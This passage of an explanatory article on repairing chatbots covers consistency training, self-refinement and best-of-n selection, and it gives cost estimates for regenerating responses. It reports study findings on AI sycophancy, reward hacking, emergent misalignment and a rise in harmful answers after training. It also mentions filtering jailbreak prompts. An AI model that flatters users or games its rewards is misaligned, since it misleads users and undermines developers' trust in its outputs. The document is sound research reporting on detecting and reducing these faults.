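If training had no systematic effect, a fault would decrease in about half of the runs. Compared with that baseline, reward hacking and emergent misalignment tended to decrease, while sycophancy usually increased. The researchers think pressure to be consistent reduced the cheating because it took many different forms, but didn't reduce the sycophancy because nearly all the sycophantic replies followed the same template of validation and praise.

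This seems to contradict the DeepMind results because the two studies started with different models. DeepMind's models usually gave good answers to clean prompts, so consistency training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models had already learned to be sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. The amount of earlier training mattered too. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percentage points on average in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions. A finished chatbot in need of repair is more like the instruction-trained versions, but if it already flatters its users, its developer shouldn't rely on sycophancy staying level.

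One of the seven methods, self-refinement, resembles critique and revision without a written principle. The model drafts a reply and is then told to review and improve it. Self-refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 points on average, while training on a single plain reply to each prompt left it almost unchanged. A model asked for a "better" reply may make it more agreeable, although the study doesn't establish this.

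The researchers also give a test for any process that samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the chance that a reply with score $s$ is bad. Picking the top reply makes bad responses less common if $\eta$ falls as the score rises, but more common if $\eta$ rises, and in that case sampling more replies makes the problem worse. In most of their experiments $\eta$ was nearly flat, so choosing among replies made little difference. A developer can plot $\eta$ for its own grader using the 500 replies that experts have already labelled.

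Harmfulness also rose on a separate test of harmful requests, outside the faults under study. The average went from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. These were artificial models, and model graders did much of the scoring, but an increase in nearly every run is a good reason to repeat the whole set of safety tests after consistency training.

### Why regeneration is sometimes expensive

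Regenerating responses costs a few hundred dollars if the current model already behaves well with the right prompt. If it doesn't, token use rises only moderately, but people have to find and correct far more mistakes.

With the imperfect grader in the earlier example, about 8% of the accepted responses are bad if the model gets 70% of its drafts right, and 46% are bad if it gets only 20% right. In the second case, experts should read the whole set before any developer trains on it. Reading it takes 833 hours, and rewriting the bad responses by hand takes another 1,150. At $86 an hour, the total is about $170,600, only about a fifth less than the $215,000 that human writing would have cost. With the model that gets 70% right, the same full check and repair would cost about $88,900.

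Consistency training depends on the current model in the same way. Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak prompts whose clean versions the model already refused, which protected the training data but left out the requests the model handled worst. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds no new knowledge and that the training signal gets worse if no prompt makes the teacher behave correctly.

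If the chatbot gives the user in Łódź a productivity tip even when it is given only the last message, there is no good answer for it to copy. The developer would have to add the policy to the prompt, use a stronger model or ask a person to write the reply. A trial on 100 conversations would show which of these the developer needs. The trial would cost about $8 for the model and $700 for an expert to read the results, at the prices above.
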